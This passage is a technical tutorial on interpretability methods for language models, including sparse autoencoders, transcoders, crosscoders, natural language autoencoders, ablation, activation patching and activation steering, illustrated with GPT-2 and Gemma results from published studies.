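An SAE never reconstructs its input perfectly, and the feature someone is looking for may be in the part it leaves out. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) studied this error, *x* − *x̂*, mainly in SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, near the middle of the model. A linear function of the activation predicted about half of the error and over 90% of the variation in its size, so the error is not just random noise. Larger SAEs also tended to do poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

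"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" divides the variance an SAE leaves unexplained into features the SAE hasn't learned, other error that is linearly predictable, and nonlinear error. A larger SAE can learn some of the missing features. The nonlinear error seems to contain fewer of them, so adding latents may not reduce it much. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier parts of the model did reduce it.

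A user can test whether an SAE is missing a feature, such as one for Christmas, by training a probe on the SAE's reconstruction error. If the probe detects Christmas passages much better than any small group of latents does, the SAE has failed to capture the feature properly. Unusually high reconstruction error on those passages is another warning sign.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAE latents matched a model's features well, they should make good classifiers, especially with little training data. Chanin and colleagues' first-letter results suggest that they don't, since no SAE's best latents performed as well as an ordinary logistic probe.

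*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. It includes conditions in which SAEs might be expected to help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts. Probes on SAE latents did best on some datasets, but with so many datasets and methods, some wins will be due to chance. The researchers therefore used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Including SAE probes did not consistently improve results.

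*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared methods for concept detection and steering on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The difference of means was among the best methods for detection, and SAEs were far behind. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs again weren't competitive.

However, the benchmark chose each SAE latent by a description of what activates it, which can be a poor guide to the latent's effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, also from 2025. When they kept only latents with a clear effect on the output, steering worked two to three times as well and became competitive with methods trained on labelled data.

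In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests that weren't in the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. Probes restricted to a few SAE latents could fit the training data but did clearly worse on the new kinds of requests. A probe on the SAE's full reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded useful information. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, though it still thought SAEs were useful for exploring data.

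SAEBench tested over 200 SAEs of several types and found that better reconstruction at the same sparsity didn't reliably lead to better results on other tasks. It is therefore a mistake to choose an SAE by explained variance alone.

SAEs can reveal concepts that researchers didn't know to look for, an advantage that these comparisons mostly don't test. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue for this use in a 2025 paper whose title recommends using SAEs "to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts". This is a good defence of SAEs, but it makes them the start of an investigation. Once a latent has suggested a concept, a researcher can write labelled texts and test the concept with a probe. A researcher who already has a concept in mind, such as Christmas, should start with the probe.

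### Matryoshka SAEs

Another response is to change how SAEs learn. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several smaller SAEs. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues described the method in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* in 2025. The reconstruction loss is a sum over group sizes *m*,

*L* = Σ_m ‖*x* − *x̂*₁…ₘ‖²

where *x̂*₁…ₘ uses only the first *m* latents. With sizes of 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000, for instance, the first 2,000 latents must give a reasonable reconstruction without any of the others.

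This discourages absorption. If the holiday latent is among the first 2,000 and the Christmas latent isn't, leaving the holiday latent off on Christmas texts would increase the smallest SAE's error. Absorption can still occur between two latents in the same group.

In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction but substantially better at separating features, and the advantage grew with size. Google used this training method for Gemma Scope 2, which is another reason to start with Gemma 3. Gerasimov and colleagues have a different fix for unstable latents. They collected latents from many SAEs and initialized a new SAE with the ones that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as a normal one.

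### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes what is present at one point in a model. A transcoder describes what an MLP does. It takes the MLP's input *r* and uses a few active latents to predict the MLP's output, with a loss such as

*L* = ‖MLP(*r*) − *x̂*(*r*)‖² + *λ*‖*f*‖₁

Each latent therefore has a reading direction in the MLP's input and a writing direction in its output, just as a neuron does. A researcher can estimate the direct effect of a latent in layer 18 on one in layer 21 by taking the dot product of the first latent's writing direction with the second's reading direction. An SAE on the output of layer 18 doesn't provide this connection because it doesn't describe how the MLP produced that output.

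In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda tested transcoders, which imitate a model's MLP layers, on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Transcoders were at least as good as SAEs on sparsity, on preserving the model's predictions, and in a blind comparison of how interpretable the latents were. The researchers also used them to trace how GPT-2 Small picks a year later than the one in the prompt. But a transcoder can produce the right output through a different computation from the MLP's, so connections found with one still need testing in the original model.

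A crosscoder reads several layers at once. This suits the residual stream, where one feature may persist over many layers and separate SAEs would each have to learn it again. From the activations *x*_ℓ at each layer ℓ, it computes one list of latents *z* and uses it to reconstruct every layer:

*z* = *S*(ReLU(Σ_ℓ *E*_ℓᵀ*x*_ℓ + *b*)),  *x̂*_ℓ = *D*_ℓ*z* + *b*_ℓ

*E*_ℓ and *D*_ℓ are the encoder and decoder for layer ℓ, and *S* keeps only the largest latents, as in BatchTopK.

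Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (*fmxcoders*, 2026) found that ordinary crosscoders mostly fail to combine layers. They trained crosscoders on eight points in the middle layers of four models, including GPT-2 Small. To see which layers a latent depends on, they set each layer's input to zero in turn and measured the relative change *s*_ℓ in the latent's activation. Their score, Σ*s*_ℓ / max *s*_ℓ, runs from 1 for dependence on a single layer to 8 for equal dependence on all. The average was only about 2, although the decoder directions were nearly equal in size across layers. A latent that scores about 2 may still depend mostly on one layer. If removing one layer changes the activation by 80% and removing each of the other seven changes it by 10%, the score is 1.9.

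Their version builds the weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared factors, so the layers can't learn independently. During training, it also hides each layer's input with 5% probability but still requires the crosscoder to reconstruct that layer. A latent that depends on only one layer then fails whenever that layer is hidden.

The table gives average F1 scores, in percent, on six classification tasks:

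| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65.7 | 64.8 |
| Ordinary crosscoder | 67.6 | 51.2 |
| Shared factors only | 78.3 | 81.9 |
| Shared factors and hidden layers | 73.5 | 73.0 |

Sharing factors alone gives the best classification, but the dependence score roughly doubles only when training also hides layers, which lowers F1. The paper's main reported gain, 10 to 30 points over ordinary crosscoders, comes from the version trained without hiding layers.

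In GPT-2 Small, the crosscoder with both changes had 2,045 latents that GPT-4o-mini classified as representing a meaning rather than a surface pattern, compared with 160 for the ordinary crosscoder. Demou and colleagues warn that GPT-4o-mini doesn't always make this distinction reliably. They also trained each version only once, so it is unknown how consistent the latents would be across random seeds.

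### Putting activations into words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of latents with a written description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation.

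The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that supplies the activation. The researchers first train both on summaries of the text that produced each activation, because the verbalizer writes nonsense without this step. Then the reconstructor learns to reduce its error, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning to write descriptions that lead to smaller errors. A penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior helps keep the verbalizer's descriptions readable. For three Claude models, the finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 30 to 40% after training on the summaries alone.

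That figure doesn't show that the descriptions are true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the figure compares vectors rather than claims. The reconstruction loss doesn't penalise a false statement if the reconstructor can still use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions sometimes get details plainly wrong, such as naming a king the text doesn't mention, although the general theme is usually right. They put more trust in claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens.

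A description can also help the reconstructor by quoting the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested an NLA that reads activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions copied 11.2 tokens in a row on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for this NLA. The paper's other evaluations suggest that copying isn't yet a major problem, but a text-only reconstructor is a useful baseline for any NLA.

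Tests other than reconstruction provide better evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to fit a mouse instead, then passed both descriptions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another case, descriptions helped explain why an early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. They pointed to an assumption that the user was a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data.

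According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an NLA also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model with little loss of explained variance. NLAs are available for several open models, so a beginner can use them to get ideas. They are less suitable for GPT-2 XL because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model, and GPT-2 XL generates weak text, so the descriptions would probably be poor.

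### Checks before reporting a latent

A latent needs to pass more than a reading of its top-activating examples before anyone calls it a feature:

1. Read examples from the whole activation range and count the different tokens that activate the latent. If there are only one or two, describe it as a token detector.
2. Write texts that should activate it, including specific cases such as Christmas for a holiday latent. For every miss, check whether a more specific latent is active instead.
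3. Train a sparse probe on one latent, then two, then four. A clear jump in F1 suggests that the feature is split.
4. Compare the latent with a difference-of-means probe and with word counts on the same new texts. If the probe does much better, the latent covers only part of the concept.
5. Look for the same direction in an SAE with another seed. For GPT-2 XL, training a second SAE on the same activations adds only about a quarter to the computation. For GPT-2 Small, Bloom's layer-10 SAE and OpenAI's layer-9 SAE read from the same point, so they provide a ready-made comparison.
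6. Train an SAE with the same settings on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If it has an equally good latent for the concept, training the language model didn't create the feature.
7. Report the SAE's type, size, L0 and unexplained variance, how many latents you inspected, and how you chose this one. A latent picked from 25,000 for its clear examples is weaker evidence than one that passed a test chosen in advance.

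## Testing whether the model uses a feature

Even a latent or probe that passes every check on its activations may play no part in the model's predictions. Three different claims about a feature need three kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Test | What a Christmas feature should do |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | probe on new texts | separate Christmas passages from others |
| The model uses it | ablation or activation patching | worsen predictions on Christmas text when removed, with little effect elsewhere |
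| Changing it has the effect its label predicts | steering | produce text about Christmas when added |

Pushing a model's activations strongly along a direction may change its output even if the activations hardly vary along that direction on ordinary text. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction.

### Removing a feature

Ablation removes a feature or fixes it at a constant. For a neuron, the researcher overwrites its activation. For a direction *d* of length 1 in the residual stream *h*, the researcher changes only the part of the stream that lies along *d*:

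*h*′ = *h* + (*a*_new − *h* · *d*) *d*

The three versions of ablation differ in the value they use for *a*_new. Zero ablation sets it to 0, mean ablation sets it to the feature's average activation over a collection of texts, and resampled ablation sets it to the feature's activation on another text.

The choice of ablation method can make a large difference. Suppose the reading *h* · *d* averages 4 on ordinary text and 6 on Christmas text. Zero ablation removes all 6, although only 2 are related to Christmas, so it may damage predictions on every kind of text. Mean ablation sets the reading to about 4. Resampling might set it to 3.5 or 4.7, values that the later layers normally receive, but the result depends on the text sampled, so it takes several draws.

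Mean ablation is a better default than zero ablation, with a separate mean for each token position if the activation depends on position. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that zero has no special meaning for an activation. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a library for studying reward models, warns that zero ablation always takes the model outside its normal range.

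The safest way to remove an SAE latent is to subtract its activation times its decoder direction from the original residual stream. Replacing the whole stream with an edited reconstruction would mix the effect of removing the latent with the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error.

### Swapping activations between two prompts

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value on a specific other text. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which should continue with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which should continue with "Rome":

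1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the scores of "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but insert one stored activation from the Eiffel Tower run. This could be the output of the layer-20 MLP at the last token of the landmark's name.
4. Compare the scores with those from step 2. If "Paris" has gained on "Rome", the inserted activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.
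5. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

The two names must have the same number of tokens. To test a single direction, the researcher can use the ablation formula with *a*_new set to the reading from the Eiffel Tower run, which leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Patching can find only the parts of the model that respond to a difference between the prompts. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre finds where the model handles the landmark, while swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" finds where it selects which fact to recall. Neither swap would reveal a component that only recognises that the text is in English. For the Christmas feature, the passages about the glass star and the wet coat would work well if their tokens line up.

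The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Copying an Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum run, called denoising, tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer "Paris". Noising does the reverse, copying a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run to test whether the original activation was necessary for that answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between noising and denoising with an invented mechanism that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. Noising finds the head, because corrupting its output in the normal run stops the model from predicting "Prize". Denoising starts from a run in which both words have been replaced with random ones, and it misses the head because restoring the head's output alone still leaves the neuron without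 "Peace".

When either of two components is enough to produce the answer, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still works. When both components are needed, corrupting one removes the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Testing both restoration and corruption can reveal both arrangements.

### Why logits are better than probabilities

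Logits are the token scores that go into the softmax. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities:

*p*(Paris) / *p*(Rome) = *e*^(logit(Paris) − logit(Rome))

Zhang and Nanda put the effect of a patch on a scale from the corrupted run to the clean one:

effect = (*D*_patched − *D*_corrupted) / (*D*_clean − *D*_corrupted)

where *D* is logit(Paris) − logit(Rome). If *D* is 4 for the Eiffel Tower, −4 for the Colosseum and 0 after patching, the effect is 0.5, so the patch has done half the work of changing the answer.

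The same increase in a token's logit can change its probability by very different amounts. Raising the logit of "Paris" by 2 takes its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.01% to only 0.07%. A component that promotes every city name equally would also raise the probability of "Paris", even though it doesn't help the model choose between Paris and Rome. The logit difference between the two cities cancels this effect, which is why *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends it.

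Probabilities can also hide components that lower the right answer's score, because a probability near zero has almost no room to fall. Zhang and Nanda tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified two main attention heads that lower the score of the correct name. When the researchers corrupted the prompts by swapping names, they found both heads using the logit difference but only one using probability.

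The logit difference compares only the two cities, so it may not change at all if a patch makes the model predict "the" instead. The KL divergence covers all tokens, so it is worth calculating too. For a topic such as Christmas, which has no single correct next word, a researcher can compare the average logits of Christmas words with those of similar words about another holiday.

### Fact recall in GPT-2 XL, tested again

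How important the middle layers look depends on how the subject is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of facts. They either added random noise to the subject, as in Meng, Bau and colleagues' causal tracing, or replaced it with a similar subject. In both cases, they restored the MLP activations at the subject's last token, five neighbouring layers at a time.

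The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a much weaker one with replaced subjects. The peak with noise was two to five times as high as with replaced subjects across different numbers of layers restored together.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise puts the model into a state it never enters on real text. In GPT-2 Small, the noise made a head that normally helps with the John and Mary task look harmful. They don't claim that the noise results are illusory, and the two methods test slightly different things. Noise can destroy the information that the subject is a landmark at all, while a swap changes only which landmark it is. Even so, the evidence for a special role of the MLPs around layer 16 is weaker than it seemed from causal tracing alone.

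### Steering GPT-2 XL

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, changed what GPT-2 XL writes by adding the difference between its activations on two short prompts. At the input to layer *l*, the new residual stream is

*h*′ = *h* + *c* (*h*₊ − *h*₋)

where *h*₊ comes from a prompt with the desired property, *h*₋ from a contrasting prompt, and *c* is the strength. The two prompts are padded to the same length, and the addition starts at the first token of the text that the model is to continue. This method, activation addition, needs no training.

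| Prompts for *h*₊ and *h*₋ | Layer | *c* | Text to continue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anger" and "Calm" | 20 | 10 | I think you're | insults |
| "Bush did 9/11 because" and a space | 23 | 1 | Barack Obama was born in | "a secret CIA prison" |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France" | 24 | 10 | To see the eiffel tower, people flock to | "the Vatican" |
| "Love" and a space | 10 | 3 | I hate you because | still insults |
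| "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly" | 20 | 100 | I went up to my friend and said | broken sentences about weddings |

Each successful example in the table is the best of three attempts, and the researchers tried various prompt pairs to find ones that worked, so the examples show that steering is possible but not how often it succeeds.

A wedding vector, made from "weddings" and a space, provides better evidence. At layer 16 with *c* = 1, it lowered GPT-2 XL's perplexity by 12.5% on sentences about weddings and by 0.6% on unrelated sentences. This differs from the effect of inserting an extra word, since putting "weddings" in front of each sentence lowered perplexity by 11% on the wedding sentences but raised it by 13% on the others.

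It also raised the probability of "bride" to about five times its normal value. It roughly doubled the probabilities of the tokens "OG" and "08" too, which is harder to explain. Turner and colleagues conjecture that GPT-2 XL stores these in superposition with weddings, in which case adding one feature would unavoidably add a little of the others.

In a sweep over GPT-2 XL's layers, the wedding vector's effect rose until layer 6, well before the middle third, and then declined. At layer 6, over 90% of completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without steering. This contradicts the paper's general statement that steering works best in the middle layers.

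More abstract properties may be better added at later layers. Turner and colleagues report that the conspiracy vector in the table works better at layer 23, which is in the middle third. But they usually searched only layers 6 to 24, and the wedding sweep measured the number of wedding words, not how much adding the vector at each layer damaged other text. The best layer for adding a feature also may not be the best for reading it, since anything added at layer 6 carries forward to later layers.

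At layer 20, adding the difference between the activations for "Anger" and "Calm" produced angry text, while adding the difference between the two words' embeddings had at most a small effect. So at least in the case of anger, the steering vector is more than a difference between word embeddings, and the layers between the embedding and layer 20 must have computed something that matters for the effect.

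A single pair of prompts may differ in ways nobody intended. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues average the difference in activations over many pairs of examples and add the result at every token after the user's prompt. With balanced pairs, this average is the same as the difference-of-means direction from probing, so one set of texts can supply both the probe and the steering vector, though the test prompts should still be new.

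### Controls for a steering experiment

A large change in the output isn't evidence that a direction is meaningful. Turner and colleagues found that random vectors changed the next-token probabilities more than an anger vector of the same length did. A random vector as long as the anger vector at *c* = 1 had little visible effect on the text. At *c* = 10, the text changed noticeably but stayed coherent.

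A comparison of the Christmas direction with random directions should measure the predicted change, such as the number of Christmas words the model produces. If the Christmas direction leads to more of them than each of 99 random directions of the same length, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 100. Directions for other features, such as Easter or tax law, are a harder control, because later layers are more likely to respond to them than to random directions.

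Steering should also leave unrelated abilities unchanged. The wedding vector hardly changed GPT-2 XL's answers to general-knowledge questions, such as what a salad spinner removes from salad. To test this for a Christmas direction, a researcher could compare perplexity on recipes, news reports and code with and without steering.

Testing a range of strengths is more informative than testing one. The number of Christmas words should rise gradually with *c*, and a negative *c* should make them rarer in texts that would otherwise contain them. Reporting the strength relative to the normal length of the stream helps, because the added vectors can be very large. At *c* = 10, the anger vector is nearly ten times as long as the stream it is added to, so it makes up about 90% of the next layer's input at those tokens.

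Finally, the steered text has to remain readable. Text that only repeats "Christmas" would get a perfect score for topic. When Turner and colleagues steered another model, OPT, to continue positive film reviews in a negative tone, the success rate rose from 17.5% to 43.2%. But disfluency, measured as the perplexity of the continuations under a GPT-3 model, also rose, from 8.95 to 24.2. A competing method would look clearly better on its success rate of 63.1% alone, but its disfluency was 68.4.

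### Why a feature can matter more than a test suggests

Other components can compensate for an ablation, which is called self-repair. In the John and Mary task, removing a head that copies the correct name causes backup heads to start copying it. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, one study found that self-repair replaced about 70% of the lost effect. With that much compensation, removing a head that normally adds 1 to the logit of the right answer would lower the logit by only 0.3.

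The model may also have copies of a feature in neighbouring layers. That would explain why Huang and colleagues saw effects in GPT-2 XL's middle and late layers only when they changed several layers together.

A researcher can check for copies by ablating the direction in one layer, then in several, then in every layer from the first one where a probe detects it. If ablating the layers together does much more damage than the sum of ablating each one alone, the layers probably compensate for each other. The researcher can check for self-repair by recording whether later heads or MLPs promote the right answer more strongly after the ablation than before it.

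A test can also fail because the feature isn't needed to predict the next token in the texts used. Removing a Christmas feature can't hurt the prediction much if the next token is the second half of a common word. A better test uses passages where the topic helps predict the next word, such as "tree" after a description of someone hanging a glass star on a branch.

### Why a direction can work without being the model's own

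Adding a large enough multiple of a direction can change the output in ways that have little to do with normal processing. The wedding vector with *c* = 100 did produce text about weddings, but the sentences became incoherent. Measuring how much the activation along the direction varies on real text helps show whether an addition is realistic. If the activation is about 1 on ordinary passages and 6 on Christmas passages, adding 5 tests a realistic change, while adding 50 creates a state the model would never reach by itself.

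Adding a direction at a realistic strength can change the output as expected even if the model doesn't use that direction to recognise the feature. For example, GPT-2 XL scores the token " Christmas" using a stored vector. Adding that vector to the residual stream after the last layer makes the model more likely to write "Christmas", because it directly raises the token's score. This result isn't evidence of how the model recognises a passage about Christmas.

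The best way to check whether the model uses a Christmas direction is to ablate it on ordinary text about Christmas. If removing the direction makes the next words harder to predict on that text but not on other text, the model probably uses it. If steering with the direction works but ablating it has no effect, even across several layers, the direction may be only a convenient way to control the output.

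Anyone who wants to steer with SAE latents should choose them by their effect on the output, as Arad, Mueller and Belinkov did. A practical procedure is to amplify each candidate latent on short neutral texts, keep those that promote the expected words without making the text incoherent, and then test those on new prompts. It favours latents with a direct effect on words, so it may reject one that correctly detects text about Christmas but passes the result to later layers.

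### Single-token latents at different depths

The simplest latents to test are those that respond to only one word and its variants. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed such latents from five models at every layer that had an SAE. This gave 208 combinations of layer and SAE, as some models had two types of SAE. For each latent, they measured how much removing it lowered the logit of its own token, and compared this with the effect of removing other latents that were about equally active.

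Removing single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more in 178 of the 208 cases, after correction for the number of tests. The effect grew with depth. For Google's SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. A drop of 0.262 reduces a token's odds by about 23%, so even latents in the last quarter have a modest effect on average.

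Cho and colleagues used the logit lens to track changes in later layers, and found that removing early latents caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption there as removing late ones. Early latents have more layers after them, which may explain part of the difference. Still, measuring only the final logit would understate the importance of early latents.

The word "necessary" in the title is too strong for what these numbers measure. At places where a token's latent is already active, the researchers record that token's score as the *next* token. But "Paris" rarely follows "Paris", for example, so lowering its score may not make the prediction worse. Gemma also uses the same vectors for reading and scoring tokens, and the researchers selected latents whose decoder directions resemble those vectors, so removing such a direction tends to lower the token's score almost automatically. However,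 when they compared the latents with others that matched token vectors equally well, the effect remained significant in eight of nine tests.

The paper also reports that results depend on the SAE family. With LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Llama models, the token kept roughly its old rank after 96 to 98% of removals, compared with 62 to 71% for Google's SAEs on Gemma 2. Cho and colleagues conclude that other latents compensate for the loss in LlamaScope. But they tested LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model, so the difference could come from the language models rather than the SAEs. They also measured the rank at the layer where they removed the latent, before any later component could respond. A stable rank there could mean the stream already contains the same information elsewhere, or that the latent contributed little.

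Comparisons of two SAE families on the same Gemma models found differences, so it makes sense to repeat an ablation whenever the SAE changes. The study's latents are also a poor guide to abstract features. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of single-token latents are in layer 0.

### Reading a latent's role from the weights

A latent can matter without promoting any recognisable word, for instance by changing where attention looks. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, estimate a latent's role from the weights alone, by comparing its directions with the parts of the model around it:

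- its reading direction with the token embeddings, to find words that activate it
- its writing direction with the vectors that score output tokens, to find words that it promotes
- its writing direction with the query and key weights of the next layer's attention heads, to find whether it changes what a token looks for or how much attention it attracts

One study calls a latent "semantic" if its ten best-matching tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's own vectors, and if a few tokens dominate the scores. In Gemma 2, about a quarter of the latents met this definition on average. The share was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end.

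In Llama 3.1 8B, which uses separate vectors for input and output tokens, latents that matched input words were common in early layers and almost absent after the first third of the layers. Latents that matched output words were almost absent at first but made up over half of the latents in the last layer. The exact shares depend on the thresholds the researchers chose, but the changes with depth were fairly stable when the thresholds varied.

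Liu and Deng then checked these readings by ablation. They compared each semantic latent with a non-semantic one from the same layer that was active on the same token and had a writing direction of equal length. Removing the semantic latent changed the logit of its best-matching token more in 88 to 100% of pairs. Typical changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. The tests used the text that activates each latent most, so the results probably exaggerate its usual effect.

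The weights can also be used to find latents that affect attention. Removing latents that seemed to control what a token attends to changed the relevant attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing matched latents, taking the median in each experiment. For latents that seemed to attract attention, the ratio ranged from 9 to 37. These tests show that the latents affect attention, but not that the change in attention affects the final prediction.

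Liu and Deng also report that latents interact most strongly with attention in the middle layers. The evidence is weaker here, because their measure averages a latent's attention scores over all possible targets. Adding the same amount to every target's score doesn't change the softmax output, so a latent can have a high average without changing where attention goes.

Like Gemma, GPT-2 XL uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, so its middle-layer latents may also match few recognisable words. If a Christmas latent in layer 20 promotes a meaningless list of tokens, the next step is to check which heads in layer 21 read its direction and whether their attention changes when the latent is removed.

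## What has been found in middle layers

Researchers have found neurons, directions and latents in the middle layers of language models that correspond to many recognisable properties, including topics, places, dates, emotions and reasoning steps that the model does not write out. The evidence for some of these is only a set of top-activating examples, while others have passed a test on new text. A few have passed a causal test, in which changing the activation changed the output as expected.

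### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

If several models trained from different random weights all develop a neuron for the same thing, that neuron is unlikely to be an accident of training. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to find interpretable neurons without examining them one by one. The study covered five GPT-2 Small models and five 24-layer GPT-2 Medium models, each trained from a different seed, and repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M.

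For each neuron in one model, they searched the other four for the neuron with the most similar activations over 100 million tokens. They then repeated the search using random mixtures of each layer's neurons. The mixtures contain the same information, so a neuron that matches a mixture as well as it matches any single neuron has no real counterpart. The score is the difference, averaged over the other four models:

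excess correlation = average of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixture)

A neuron counts as universal if its first average best correlation exceeds its second by more than 0.5. For example, a neuron with averages of 0.8 and 0.2 qualifies because the difference is 0.6.

Only 1,253 of GPT-2 Medium's 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, were universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 Small, or about 1,530 neurons, which is more than in GPT-2 Medium even though Small has fewer neurons overall. Universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, which would make them harder to find in GPT-2 XL. But Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT-2 Small and has a much lower share, so size can't be the only reason, and two model sizes are too few to show a trend.

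Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation, and many fell into families:

| Family | What the neurons do | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | respond to one word or piece of a word | first two layers |
| Position | respond to a token's place in the text, whatever the token is | layers 0 to 2 |
| Previous token | respond when the token before was, say, a comma | layers 4 to 6 |
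| Grammar | respond to negation, plurals or verb forms | no particular depth |
| Topic | respond to medical text, or to places in Canada | no pattern reported |
| Prediction | raise the scores of a set of tokens, such as years | from about halfway |
| Suppression | lower the scores of such a set | last few layers |

The topic neurons are the closest to what Nanda asks for in his problems. Besides the Canada neuron, there are neurons for places in Japan and Latin America, and many that respond to text in languages other than English. Gurnee and colleagues think they missed many more, because a program can label commas far more easily than topics.

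They tested labels on whole bodies of text rather than on top-activating examples. If a share *β* of tokens has the label, the test measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation *v* the label explains:

variance explained = 1 − [(1 − *β*) · Var(*v* | no label) + *β* · Var(*v* | label)] / Var(*v*)

Suppose 1% of tokens are about Canada, and a neuron's activation is 4 on all of them and 0 elsewhere. The neuron's score is 1. If its activation is also 4 on another 1% of tokens unrelated to Canada, the score falls to about 0.5, although its top-activating examples might all still be about Canada.

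The input to a universal neuron's activation function is usually negative and occasionally very positive, whereas the inputs of other neurons roughly follow a bell curve. This difference is easy to measure on a sample of text, so it could help narrow down the 102,400 neurons in GPT-2 XL's middle third, although the study did not include that model.

Some middle-layer neurons control attention rather than represent a topic. An attention head is switched off when it puts nearly all its attention on the marker at the start of a text. The head's weights always add up to 1, so this leaves little attention for other tokens, and in a typical head the marker's contribution is about 19 times smaller than an average token's.

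To test whether neurons use this switch, the researchers removed one neuron's output from the input of one head and left everything else unchanged. When they did this with a neuron in layer 4 and a head in layer 5, the head paid less attention to the marker and its output grew, so the neuron normally helps turn the head off. They also describe other neurons that turn heads on or off, including three in layer 14 that act on the same head in layer 15. Searching only for topics would miss neurons like these.

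### Neurons in GPT-2 XL itself

The main source for GPT-2 XL is OpenAI's set of neuron explanations, but researchers had to find many of the interesting neurons themselves. According to OpenAI's credits, Dan Mossing found neurons for similes by comparing neurons with simple baselines that predict activations from the token alone. Such a baseline predicts the same activation for "like" in "she sings like a bird" and "I like birds", so it does badly on a neuron that responds only to the simile.

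Steven Bills found a neuron that responds when a pattern breaks. OpenAI later described a similar latent in GPT-2 Small. The two findings come from different models and methods, which makes it more likely that responding to broken patterns is a real feature of such models.

These neurons are still only candidate features, because Huang and colleagues found little or no causal support for even the highest-scoring of OpenAI's explanations.

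No one seems to have published a search of GPT-2 XL for the more abstract neurons on Nanda's list, such as ones for Christmas, sadness or teenagers. The nearest results are the steering directions for weddings and conspiracy theories, which make it plausible that the model represents such topics but don't show whether any single neuron does.

### Places and dates

Some features are quantities rather than categories. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 and Pythia models the names of tens of thousands of places, people, works and news events. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude, or a date:

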